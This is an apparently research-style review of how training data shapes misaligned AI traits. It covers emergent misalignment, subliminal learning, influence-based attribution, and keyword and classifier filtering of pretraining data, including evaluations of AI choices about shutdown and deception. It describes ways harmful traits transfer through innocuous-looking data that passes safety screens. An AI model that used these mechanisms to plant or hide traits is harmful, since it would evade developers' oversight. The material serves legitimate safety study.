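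Emergent misalignment is a natural test for attribution methods because the bad answers in the training data share few words with the hostile answers the model later gives. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on narrow bad data activates internal features for misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona", and that researchers can use these features to steer a model toward or away from misalignment. This finding doesn't show which training examples have the most effect.

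### Scoring a concept instead of a reply

An ordinary influence score depends on every word of the query. If a hostile reply about revenge also mentions privacy law, the score credits training examples for both. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tried to avoid this by replacing the reply's log-probability with the activation of a concept vector. Let $a_\ell(x)$ be the model's activations at layer $\ell$ for a text $x$, and let $v$ be the vector for a trait such as "evil". The quantity $f_v(x)=v^\top a_\ell(x)$ measures how strongly the text activates the trait. In the sign convention used earlier, the new score for a training example $z$ is

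$$\mathcal{I}_v(z)=-\,\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

It estimates how much a little extra weight on $z$ would strengthen the trait's activation on $x$. The Hessian and the training gradient are the same as before.

Kowal and colleagues also derived two cheaper scores. They first left out the Hessian and used the chain rule to split each gradient into two parts. If $J$ is the matrix that describes how the activations change with the parameters, and $g$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations, the score becomes

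$$-\,v^\top J_x J_z^\top g$$

The product $J_xJ_z^\top$ describes how an update learned from $z$ carries over to $x$. Replacing it with the identity matrix leaves $-v^\top g$, in which the query no longer appears. This is drastic, because an attribution method is largely supposed to estimate how learning carries over from one text to another.

The vector $-g$ is the direction in which the training answer pushes the activations. Kowal and colleagues approximated it by the difference between the activations for the training answer $y$ and those for the answer $\hat{y}$ that the model would have given itself. This score is called the projection difference:

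$$v^\top\left[a_\ell(p,y)-a_\ell(p,\hat{y})\right]$$

Here $p$ is the training prompt. The vector filter, the score that takes the least compute, uses only $v^\top a_\ell(p,y)$ and omits the model's own answer. The following invented numbers show how the two scores can conflict.

| Training answer | Trait activation, training answer | Trait activation, model's own answer | Projection difference | Vector filter |
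|---|---|---|---|---|
| A villain's speech, on request | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Bad medical advice | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The vector filter ranks the villain's speech first, although the model would already have written something similar and has little to learn from it.

Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with influence functions, 1,170 with Concept Influence, 142 with the projection difference and 57 with the vector filter. The vector filter was about 20 times faster than influence functions, even without counting the time needed to compute the Hessian.

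### Results of the removal tests

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to school maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. After ranking the examples with each method, they removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, retrained, and had a judge model score the answers for evil and sycophancy.

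For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. Ordinary influence functions also found examples whose removal lowered the trait score. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent of examples could make the model more evil than training on the whole dataset. With insecure code, training on the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and training on the selected examples gave roughly ten times that.

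For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. The vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples among the maths solutions. An incorrect solution doesn't look evil, so its activations reveal little about what the model will learn from it. The filter did better on a set of human-written conversations in which some examples were openly toxic. Training on the 5 percent it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score (67) as training on everything, but an evil score of 0.8 rather than 2.3.

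To see what drove the scores, Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each active on few texts. They examined one reply, which recommended violent revenge and also touched on identity checks, privacy and free speech. Ordinary influence functions ranked features for legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences highest, while Concept Influence favored features for historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality. Most of the influence of the features Concept Influence ranked highest came from the harmful half of the data.

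Kowal and colleagues think the first list comes from matching incidental topics. That explains the legal terms, but the printed reply mentions neither tax nor food, so those two entries may be noise. They also report that the top feature for Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top one for ordinary influence. This comparison means little, because one score is measured in activation and the other in log-probability.

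### Revealing abstract influence or selecting for it

A list of training examples that share a theme is weaker evidence of abstract influence when it comes from Concept Influence than when it comes from an ordinary influence function, because the researcher chose the theme by choosing the vector. The problem is worst for the vector filter, which is just a similarity search using the model's internal vectors.

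Concept Influence is less circular because it still uses the training gradient. A text about cruelty gets a negative score if training on it would weaken the trait's activation. But the method counts only influence that passes through the chosen vector. If a model learned some of its hostile replies as fixed phrases, without using that vector, the examples it learned them from could score near zero.

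Retraining shows that the high-ranked examples matter, but it doesn't settle the question either. Half of each dataset was harmful, so any method that recognises harmful content should do fairly well. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee ran a similar test on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations, removing half of the data each time.

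| Examples chosen by | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading the text | 97% | 0.0% |

The probe is a simple classifier that uses the model's activations. A language model that only read the examples did best, so good filtering on such a mixture isn't evidence that a method has found abstract influence. Still, the probe caught only slightly more of the bad advice than EK-FAC did but reduced misalignment far more, so some bad examples must have mattered more than others, or the probe removed other examples that also contributed to the misalignment.

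### When every example is bad

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, with no good advice for contrast. They then compared the effects of removing different fifths of the data, averaging each result over 12 training runs.

Instead of a concept vector, they used 44 questions with 10 answers each and weighted each answer by how much more or less aligned it was than the model's other answers to the same question. Features common to all the answers to a question tend to cancel out, as in the test suggested earlier for sycophancy.

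| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or chosen at random | about 45% |
| Most influential (EK-FAC) | about 40% |
| Least influential (EK-FAC) | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Ordinary influence scores therefore predicted, without a concept vector, something that a classifier for harmful content mostly missed. A list of top examples can look superficial and still be useful for changing a model's behaviour.

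The reason some examples were more influential is unclear. A shared theme can't explain it, because all the examples gave bad career advice. Influence correlated moderately with a judge model's ratings of how wrong and how overconfident the advice was, but selecting examples by such ratings changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence did. Paulo and colleagues don't report how many words the examples shared with the test answers. Some examples may also have been more influential partly because they teach the narrow task better. After training on only the least influential fifth, the model gave bad career advice slightly less than 80 percent of the time, compared with about 95 percent after training on the full set.

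The ranking also depended on the model. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation between 0.75 and 0.85. Across different models, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.6 for car advice, and some were negative for career and educational advice. Scores from another model were usually less effective than OLMo's own for filtering OLMo's data. If the influence came only from a meaning that any reader could recognise, we would expect the models to agree more.

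### Persona features and web text

Vetter and colleagues tried to trace misaligned characters back to pretraining. They used sparse autoencoders to look for features that became more active after training on bad advice than after training on good advice. They then strengthened individual features in models trained on good advice. Strengthening one feature, for a "harmful jailbreak persona", made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62 percent of the time.

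Next, they ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated these features. The top documents included stories about villains, descriptions of coercive control, and sarcastic writing on many subjects. This ranking is again a similarity search, and nobody outside the companies knows whether the models trained on these documents, so it is weaker evidence for the character account than it appears.

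Vetter and colleagues turned the documents into question-and-answer pairs for fine-tuning, preserving the human-written content, tone and meaning. Fine-tuning on these pairs caused almost no misalignment unless it also made the model largely incoherent. Fine-tuning on new pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote, inspired by the same documents, raised misalignment to about 10 percent in both Gemma models, with few incoherent answers.

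Pairs inspired by random documents produced less misalignment than pairs inspired by villain-related ones, so the content mattered. At the highest learning rate, misalignment was 10.4 percent with the villain-related pairs and 4.0 percent with the random pairs in Gemma 3 27B, and 6.3 and 3.8 percent in Gemma 2 9B. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the content accounts for most of the effect. That is true for Gemma 3 in this comparison, but in Gemma 2 the random pairs produced more than half as much misalignment as the villain-related pairs.

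Shared meaning was therefore not enough. The human-written text may have failed because it wasn't in the style of an assistant's answer, or the model-written text may have contained something else that mattered. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a character the model has already learned to the role of assistant, and that assistant-style text does this efficiently. Fine-tuning on human-written answers about the same themes would help distinguish between the two explanations.

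### Ordinary post-training

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied a problem that arose in OLMo 2 7B without deliberately bad training data. If a harmful request included an instruction about format, such as a word limit, the model began to comply where it had previously refused. This happened during direct preference optimisation, a training stage in which the model learns from pairs of accepted and rejected answers.

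The researchers calculated the average difference in activations between answers generated before and after this training stage. They then compared this average with the difference in activations between the accepted and rejected answers in each training pair. Removing the 30,000 most similar pairs, out of 378,000, reduced the harmful behaviour by 63 percent. This method outperformed a gradient method and a language-model judge, although both did better when only a few pairs were removed. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers instead of removing the pairs reduced the behaviour by 78 percent.

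The top and bottom of this ranking covered similar subjects, including crude comedy and sexual fiction. At the top, the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused, while at the bottom the reverse was true. Subtracting one answer from the other left mainly the choice between complying and refusing. This avoids some of the trouble attribution methods had with safe answers in *DATE-LM*.

Rosser and Lee had much less success with ordinary behaviours. They fine-tuned a partly trained version of OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10 percent of examples ranked highest by EK-FAC, a probe, activations or a language-model judge generally worked no better than removing random examples, except when the behaviour was refusal.

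The bold formatting result is particularly hard to reconcile with the phrase account. Rosser and Lee deleted every double asterisk, the marker for bold text, from the training data, and the model still used bold in just as many answers. The evidence is less direct for "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2 percent of the documents contained both "valid" and a word such as "feelings", but Rosser and Lee don't report removing exactly those documents.

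Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the behaviours. Rosser and Lee prefer the explanation that the partly trained model had already learned what an assistant is like, and any assistant-style data made it adopt that character. Alternatively, they suggest, the influence was spread thinly over the whole dataset. When they started from an earlier version of the model, filtering was somewhat more effective for the two behaviours they tested, which slightly favours the first explanation.

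Sycophancy may be similarly hard to trace. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) cites work by Blank and colleagues that found sycophancy spread so widely through preference data that probes couldn't filter it out without removing much of the data. Nautiyal's own experiment used reinforcement learning to strengthen a planted response to a nonsense word. Ranking the training steps by gradient size, without any information about the behaviour, was more than four times as accurate as chance, and on two of three runs it matched or beat the best attribution method. A high score in such a test may therefore show only that a method has found the steps where the model learned most.

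### Subliminal learning

In all these experiments, a reader can see what is wrong with the training data, but Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from data that shows no visible sign of it. In this process, called subliminal learning, a model with the trait (the teacher) writes text on an unrelated subject, and another model (the student) acquires the trait by training on that text.

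*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A system prompt tells the teacher model that it loves cats, and the teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers keep only outputs that consist entirely of numbers and separators. They then fine-tune the student model on 10,000 of these lists, without the system prompt, and ask it about its favourite animal.

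In one of their experiments, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before fine-tuning and in up to 50.4 percent after training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. Training on number sequences can also pass on harmful traits. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a student trained on sequences from a malicious teacher gave misaligned answers 29.55 percent of the time. Limiting how far the student moved along a trait direction during training reduced this to 6.45 percent.

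A list of numbers can carry information about a preference because the system prompt slightly changes which numbers the teacher is likely to write. Liu and colleagues measure this with the preference gap, the log-probability of a list under the biased prompt minus its average log-probability under neutral prompts. For lists the biased teacher writes, the average gap is never negative, and it is positive whenever the prompt changes the teacher's output at all.

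### Why the same starting weights help

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independently chosen starting weights, and they gave a mathematical reason why sharing them should help. A simplified version of the argument starts with a teacher and a student that both have parameters $\theta_0$. The teacher takes a small step $\epsilon\Delta$ towards the trait. The student then learns to imitate the teacher's outputs on some text, which can be about anything. If $J$ describes how the outputs on that text change with the parameters, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $\epsilon J\Delta$. With a squared-error loss and learning rate $\eta$, one training step moves the student by $\eta\epsilon J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's direction is

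$$\Delta^\top\left(\eta\epsilon J^\top J\Delta\right)=\eta\epsilon\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

To a first approximation, the student never moves away from the trait, because a squared length can't be negative. The calculation doesn't use the meaning of the text. If the student has different starting weights, one of the two matrices changes, and the product can be positive or negative. The argument covers only small steps and doesn't determine how large the effect will be.

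Experiments with small classifiers support it. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), a student copied extra outputs of a handwritten-digit classifier and then classified digits with 55 percent accuracy on average. The training gradient pointed slightly towards the digit task on 78 percent of the steps, but the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), students reached 75.2 percent accuracy with shared starting weights and 9.5 percent without them, about the same as with no imitation (8.4 percent).

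Liu and colleagues found a similar accumulation in language models. A single list's preference gap barely predicted the effect of one training step on that list, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. When they trained separate students on groups of lists with different average gaps, the correlation after 200 steps was between 0.77 and 0.85. The trait arose from many small effects, as the accumulation account proposes.

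### Weaker transfer between different models

Later experiments show that the same starting weights aren't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared versions of Pythia and OLMo that differ in their weights before pretraining, their training text or the order of that text. They counted how many students favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every student in a control group. The last column gives the median increase in the animal's probability among those students only.

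| Teacher and student | Students above all controls | Median increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
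| OLMo, different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer was by far strongest when the teacher and student were the same pretrained model. Sharing only the weights from before pretraining helped in Pythia but made no clear difference in OLMo. Some transfer occurred even between Pythia and OLMo.

Researchers disagree about how the numbers carry the preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that shuffling the numbers destroys the effect. But when Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random one drawn at the teacher's frequencies, 40 to 92 percent of the effect survived in Pythia, compared with only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. Nief and colleagues review one hypothesis, that raising the probability of a word such as "owl" also raises the probability of particular numbers. A model has many more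 tokens than dimensions in its internal vectors, so it can't adjust every token independently.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it was strongest at intermediate sizes of the LoRA matrices and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also largely disappeared when they removed the system prompt during the test, and wolf answers fell from 50.4 to 12.9 percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no effect in three models after training all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find one that way in Pythia-160M, so LoRA isn't essential.

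### Influence without shared words or shared meaning

A list of numbers shares no words, topic, procedure or grammatical structure with the answer "dog". Its influence comes from a statistical association inside a particular model, which neither BM25 nor a human reader could detect.

Attribution methods can sometimes detect subliminal learning. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) used EK-FAC to score each token in the number lists for its influence on one-word answers naming the teacher's favourite animal. The study then trained new students on only the highest- or lowest-scoring tenth of the tokens. For dogs in Qwen2.5-3B, the top tenth had as much effect as the whole dataset. Across three models, with three animals each, the difference in effect between the top and bottom tenths ranged from 0.25 to 1.3 times the full effect of fine-tuning.

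Ranking whole lists of numbers was unreliable. It worked well for dogs in Qwen but worse for elephants. For three of the nine combinations of model and animal, the result was indistinguishable from zero. One likely reason is that a few important tokens are scattered across many lists, so averaging the scores over a list hides them.

The successful cases had no shared words, so they show that a gradient score can measure more than word overlap. But ruling out shared words doesn't establish abstract influence. If a passage with no obvious connection to a reply ranks highly, the ranking could be noise, or the passage could have a real effect that no reader can see.

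Subliminal learning is less likely to explain the themes that Grosse and colleagues found. In the known cases, a student model is trained on text written by a model that had the trait, and transfer is weak unless the two models are nearly the same. Humans wrote the stories about spaceship computers, so those stories have no teacher model. Subliminal learning matters more for post-training data, which developers often generate with their own models, and for web text that contains earlier models' output.

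Having an unrelated model rewrite the influential passages would help show whether they affect a trait through their theme or through one model's choice of tokens. A faithful rewrite should keep most of the influence that comes from theme and remove most of the influence that comes from token choice. Retraining on the rewritten passages would then test whether the attribution scores were right.

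## Filtering pretraining data by keyword and by meaning

Developers filter pretraining data to keep models from learning things like how to build weapons. This also tests the effect of removing text from training, at a larger scale than most attribution researchers can manage. A keyword filter should weaken a trait that the model learns from specific phrases, but a trait learned from a theme should survive, because documents that express the theme in other words stay in the data. Filtering also shows directly what training without the text produces, which an influence score doesn't.

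However, most of these experiments were meant to remove a topic, and keywords were an easy way to find it. A filter that deletes a story because it contains "shut down" also deletes the story's plot and characters. So if a keyword filter weakens a trait, we learn that documents containing those words mattered, but we can't tell whether the words themselves did.

### Kinds of filter

A word blocklist is the simplest filter. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that the developers of C4, the web collection in which Chang and colleagues traced facts, discarded every document with a word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Other early developers used similar rules. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) lists rule-based filters for toxicity in T5 and pornography in BLOOM. Newer blocklists often require two listed terms for a match, or a combination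 such as "robot" and "kills".

Blocklists remove harmless text because they ignore context. A list of sexual words, for example, can block medical advice along with pornography. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites the work on C4 among studies of cultural bias in content filtering.

Blocklists also miss unwanted text that doesn't contain the listed words. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) reports that a search for cybersecurity content using 795 English keywords missed text in other languages. Since some learning carries over between languages, a model could still learn a trait from Korean documents that an English blocklist missed.

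A trained classifier is a model, usually small, that learns from labelled examples to score documents. Researchers remove the documents that score above a threshold. A classifier can catch a document that contains none of the obvious words, but some classifiers use little more than words. FastText classifiers, for example, can work from single words and pairs of neighbouring words, which makes them similar to a blocklist with learned weights.

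Researchers can also write a rule in ordinary language and ask a large model whether each document breaks it. This takes far too much compute for a whole pretraining corpus, so some researchers first select candidates with a filter that needs little compute, then use a more compute-intensive one to make the final decision.

All these methods remove whole documents, including parts that no filter would flag. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audited four filters, collecting 72,659 flagged sentences and sampling 257,210 unflagged sentences from the same documents. Token-level filtering removes only the offending tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that this gave a better trade-off than removing documents, and that it became more effective in larger models.

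In principle, token-level filtering is the best way to separate words from themes, because researchers could delete "shut down" from a story and keep the rest. But this work removed tokens related to dangerous knowledge, which are not necessarily the tokens that teach a dangerous capability. Embedding search has the same problem, since the text it finds is similar but may not be influential.

### A worked example

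Suppose a collection has a million documents, of which 10,000 are about machines that resist being switched off. A keyword filter flags 70 percent of these and 5 percent of the others. A classifier flags 90 percent of the documents on the theme, whether or not they contain a keyword, and 1 percent of the others. Half of the classifier's false positives contain a keyword.

| Filter | On the theme, removed | On the theme, missed | Off the theme, removed | Share of removed documents on the theme |
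|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 7,000 | 3,000 | 49,500 | 12% |
| Classifier | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| Keywords, then classifier | 6,300 | 3,700 | 4,950 | 56% |

The keyword filter removes only 5 percent of off-theme documents, but they make up most of what it removes because they outnumber on-theme documents 99 to 1. The two-stage system is the most precise, and its classifier reads only the 56,500 documents that the keyword filter flags instead of all one million. However, it misses the most on-theme documents, because the classifier never sees those without keywords. The two-stage system therefore suits a developer with a limited budget, but it is a poor way to test whether a theme can survive without its usual words.

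If the trait remains after keyword filtering, the cause could be the 3,000 documents the filter missed or text unrelated to machines. If the trait disappears, the cause could be the loss of the 7,000 documents on the theme or of the phrases in the other 49,500.

To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could remove different sets of 2,700 documents in separate training runs and compare the results. One run would remove the 2,700 documents on the theme that only the classifier catches, another would remove 2,700 of the 44,550 documents off the theme that only the keywords catch, and a third would remove 2,700 random documents.

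Even a good filter can miss a lot of text. O'Brien and colleagues' main pretraining set has about 410 million documents. If 1 percent were on the theme being filtered and a classifier missed a tenth of those, 410,000 of them would remain.

### Hazardous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues made the most direct comparison of filtering by keyword and by meaning, though they targeted knowledge rather than a trait. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and tried to remove knowledge related to biological weapons.

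A language model extracted technical terms for the blocklist from 15,231 scientific papers on the subject, and 6,178 terms remained after checking. The filter flagged every document containing at least two of these terms, which came to 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4 percent in a shorter final phase. The strict version of the filter removed every flagged document, while the two-stage version used a classifier to return the ones it judged harmless to the training data.

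The table shows accuracy on two sets of biology questions. The multiple-choice set excludes questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the other set, the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. Guessing would give 25 percent on both.

| Filter in main phase / final phase | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
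| Keywords / keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords / two-stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Two-stage / two-stage | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Returning the documents that the classifier approved to the training data barely changed the models' hazardous knowledge. With 868 multiple-choice questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the three filtered models are hard to tell apart.

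For the final phase of the run in the third row, the researchers replaced the removed documents with others that contained blocked terms but had passed the classifier. The model therefore saw plenty of technical vocabulary but still learned little of the hazardous content. Models seem to learn very little of this kind of knowledge from documents that share only words with the subject.

The classifier read only documents that the blocklist had flagged, so the experiment doesn't test documents that have the hazardous content but not the keywords. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the blocklist caught 98 percent of the relevant documents in their labelled test sets. But those sets were mainly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and the web pages that a language model labelled for the sets had already matched the blocklist. The 98 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that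 the blocklist would catch web pages that describe the same biology in plainer language.

Such pages may be rare, because it is hard to explain how a particular virus mutates without naming the virus or using technical terms. But a story can easily show a machine's fear of death without the words "AI" or "shutdown", so a blocklist that works well for virology could work badly for a trait such as fear of death.

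In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic pretrained models on data filtered to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They filtered the data in three ways: with a fine-tuned classifier alone, with that classifier plus a check by a prompted Claude model, and with the classifier plus a filter that measured how densely a document mentioned hazardous names.

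The classifier alone reduced accuracy on questions about these weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Since guessing would give 25 percent, this removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Performance on the tests of harmless abilities did not fall significantly. Adding the name filter did not consistently improve the results, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the classifier had already caught most of the documents with those names.

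This agrees with O'Brien and colleagues' result, since documents that only a word-based filter caught seemed to contribute little. But the comparison is less direct, because Chen and colleagues didn't pretrain a model on data filtered by names alone. So we can't tell how much it helped that the classifier also caught documents without the names.

The prompted model was the best of the methods at separating harmful from harmless text in test documents written by language models. But when Chen and colleagues used it as a second check in pretraining, the trained model did slightly better on the weapons questions instead of worse. They suspect that the test documents were too different from real pretraining data. A semantic filter's accuracy on artificial examples is therefore weak evidence that it removes a theme from web text.

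### Text about AI systems

The best evidence on dispositions comes from *Alignment Pretraining*, which trained models of the same size as O'Brien and colleagues' models, also on 550 billion tokens. The test contained 4,174 questions, each offering an AI system an aligned and a misaligned action in a situation involving deception, shutdown or power. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbook chapters about AI safety.

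For one model, the researchers used a blocklist to remove text about AI. Some terms, such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" and "RLHF", were enough to remove a document on their own. Others, such as "robot", counted only if the document also contained a word like "manipulates" or "dangerous". The researchers designed the list to catch all 230 examples of misaligned AI or similar conflicts in a labelled set while removing less than 10 percent of the training data. It flagged 9.3 percent of the documents in the main training phase.

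Other models received extra documents, about 1 percent of their training text, in which an AI system chose either the aligned or the misaligned action. These documents covered the situations in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
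|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |
| AI text removed, aligned examples added | 4% | 4% |

Removing text about AI with a blocklist clearly changed the models' choices, but this doesn't favour the phrase account, because the filter removed phrases, themes and neutral information together. The study also had no classifier-filtered model for comparison. The researchers wanted to remove a subject and accepted many false positives to do so. Terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" were among the most common reasons for removal. One removed document was a news report about a public discussion of military ethics, illustrated with a robot that finds land mines.

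The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from random choice, so its score isn't evidence of a strong misaligned disposition. Removing AI text moved the model further from chance and towards the aligned action. Without a stock character for an AI, the model may have answered more like an ordinary decent person. That would fit the character account, but nobody has tested it.

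The personality tests complicate this explanation. Before post-training, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. The researchers think it had learned too little about how an "AI system" should behave, which pushed its answers closer to random. It is unclear why the same gap would make its choices about shutdown and deception less random. The filter may have changed how the model responds to one kind of situation rather than its general disposition.

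The effect of filtering also shrank in post-training. On the article questions, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models fell from 14 percentage points to between 4 and 10, depending on the system prompt. The researchers trained only one model for each condition in the table, and their error bars cover variation between prompts, not between training runs.

The added documents provide better evidence about the role of wording. The researchers told the models writing these documents to paraphrase the test options. The aligned examples also reduced misaligned choices just as sharply on the textbook questions, whose situations the documents didn't cover. A model that had only memorised phrases from particular scenarios shouldn't improve this much on new ones.

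Still, some wording survived the paraphrasing. One test question asks about a successor that follows "the official specification document", and the printed training document for that question also contains "the official specification". The textbook questions probably share much of this vocabulary, since they also come from writing on AI safety. The researchers don't report how much word overlap remained.

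They also tried fiction as a more distant kind of example. One set of stories added a loyal AI companion to classics such as *Huckleberry Finn*, and another followed a virtuous character identified by a special token. Both did much worse than the documents about high-stakes decisions. The companion stories' weak results suggest that the general theme of a good AI is not enough. But the researchers point out that many of the tokens in fiction describe plot and scenery, and that models of this size may struggle to generalise from everyday kindness to a decision about deceiving developers.

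These results matter for attribution because developers now add such documents deliberately. According to the forum post *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, Anthropic trains on many documents that show an AI assistant doing the right thing in morally difficult situations. The text that most influences a newer assistant's good behaviour may have been produced for that purpose.

### Toxic text

Toxicity is a disposition with a longer history of filtering. Studies of it show that removing text on a theme doesn't always remove the related behaviour. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained models on data with different amounts of toxic text. More toxic text made the models' output more toxic at first, as both the phrase account and the character account predict. But it also gave the models a clearer internal representation of toxicity, and their toxicity was easier to reduce after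 pretraining. Too much toxic text could reverse this benefit.

*Alignment Pretraining* similarly found that, after post-training, the model that had seen extra misaligned examples chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model (27 percent of the time versus 35 percent) when the system prompt did not describe an AI. Examples of bad behaviour may help a model learn what to avoid.

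*Safety Pretraining* combines a safety classifier with other changes to the data, such as rewriting unsafe web text in a safer context and adding examples of refusals. O'Brien and colleagues report that models from this project and from the toxicity study, trained on filtered data and then tuned for safety, were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that filtering affects knowledge and dispositions differently. A precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, and a model that isn't trained on them can't state it. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request requires no particular fact, so a model can learn to do either from many kinds of text.

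This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far. It also complicates the predictions for filtering by meaning. A trait may survive the removal of its theme because it rests on phrases, or because the removal made it harder to correct in post-training. Researchers should therefore test filtered models before and after post-training.

### The missing comparison for traits

None of these studies compares keyword and semantic filters on a trait such as sycophancy. The results on weapons knowledge suggest that documents that only share its vocabulary contribute little to that knowledge, but we can't assume the same for sycophancy. Phrases like "You're absolutely right" could be part of sycophantic behaviour itself, whereas technical vocabulary is only part of the subject a fact belongs to.

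Studies of fine-tuning data leave the same gap. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) compared unfiltered data, a random half of the data, data filtered by a classifier, and data filtered using forecasts of a model's misalignment. On ordinary chat data, training with the forecast-guided filter added the least misalignment in all four models, though the classifier tied with it in one. The comparison didn't include a keyword filter. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), filtering harmful actions out of the data didn't remove the resulting misalignment, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it came from word choice or the structure of the examples.

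Some data may escape both kinds of filter, as subliminal learning shows. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, also found that training data can pass a safety screen and still shift a model's behaviour.

Directly comparing keyword and classifier filtering for a trait looks affordable. Each full training run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $35,000 at the researchers' assumed price. A team could do the comparison with three runs, removing documents that only a classifier catches in the first, documents that only keywords catch in the second, and random documents in the third, with the same number removed each time.

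The experiment could also be run with much less compute. When the researchers added 500 million tokens of aligned examples in a short extra phase at the end of training, the unfiltered model's misaligned choices fell to about 1 percent on both sets of questions. Another team could use the same short phase to add either stories about machines facing shutdown that avoid every keyword, or unrelated documents full of those keywords. This would show which kind of text can teach the trait, but finding out which kind taught it to existing models would still require removing documents from the original data.
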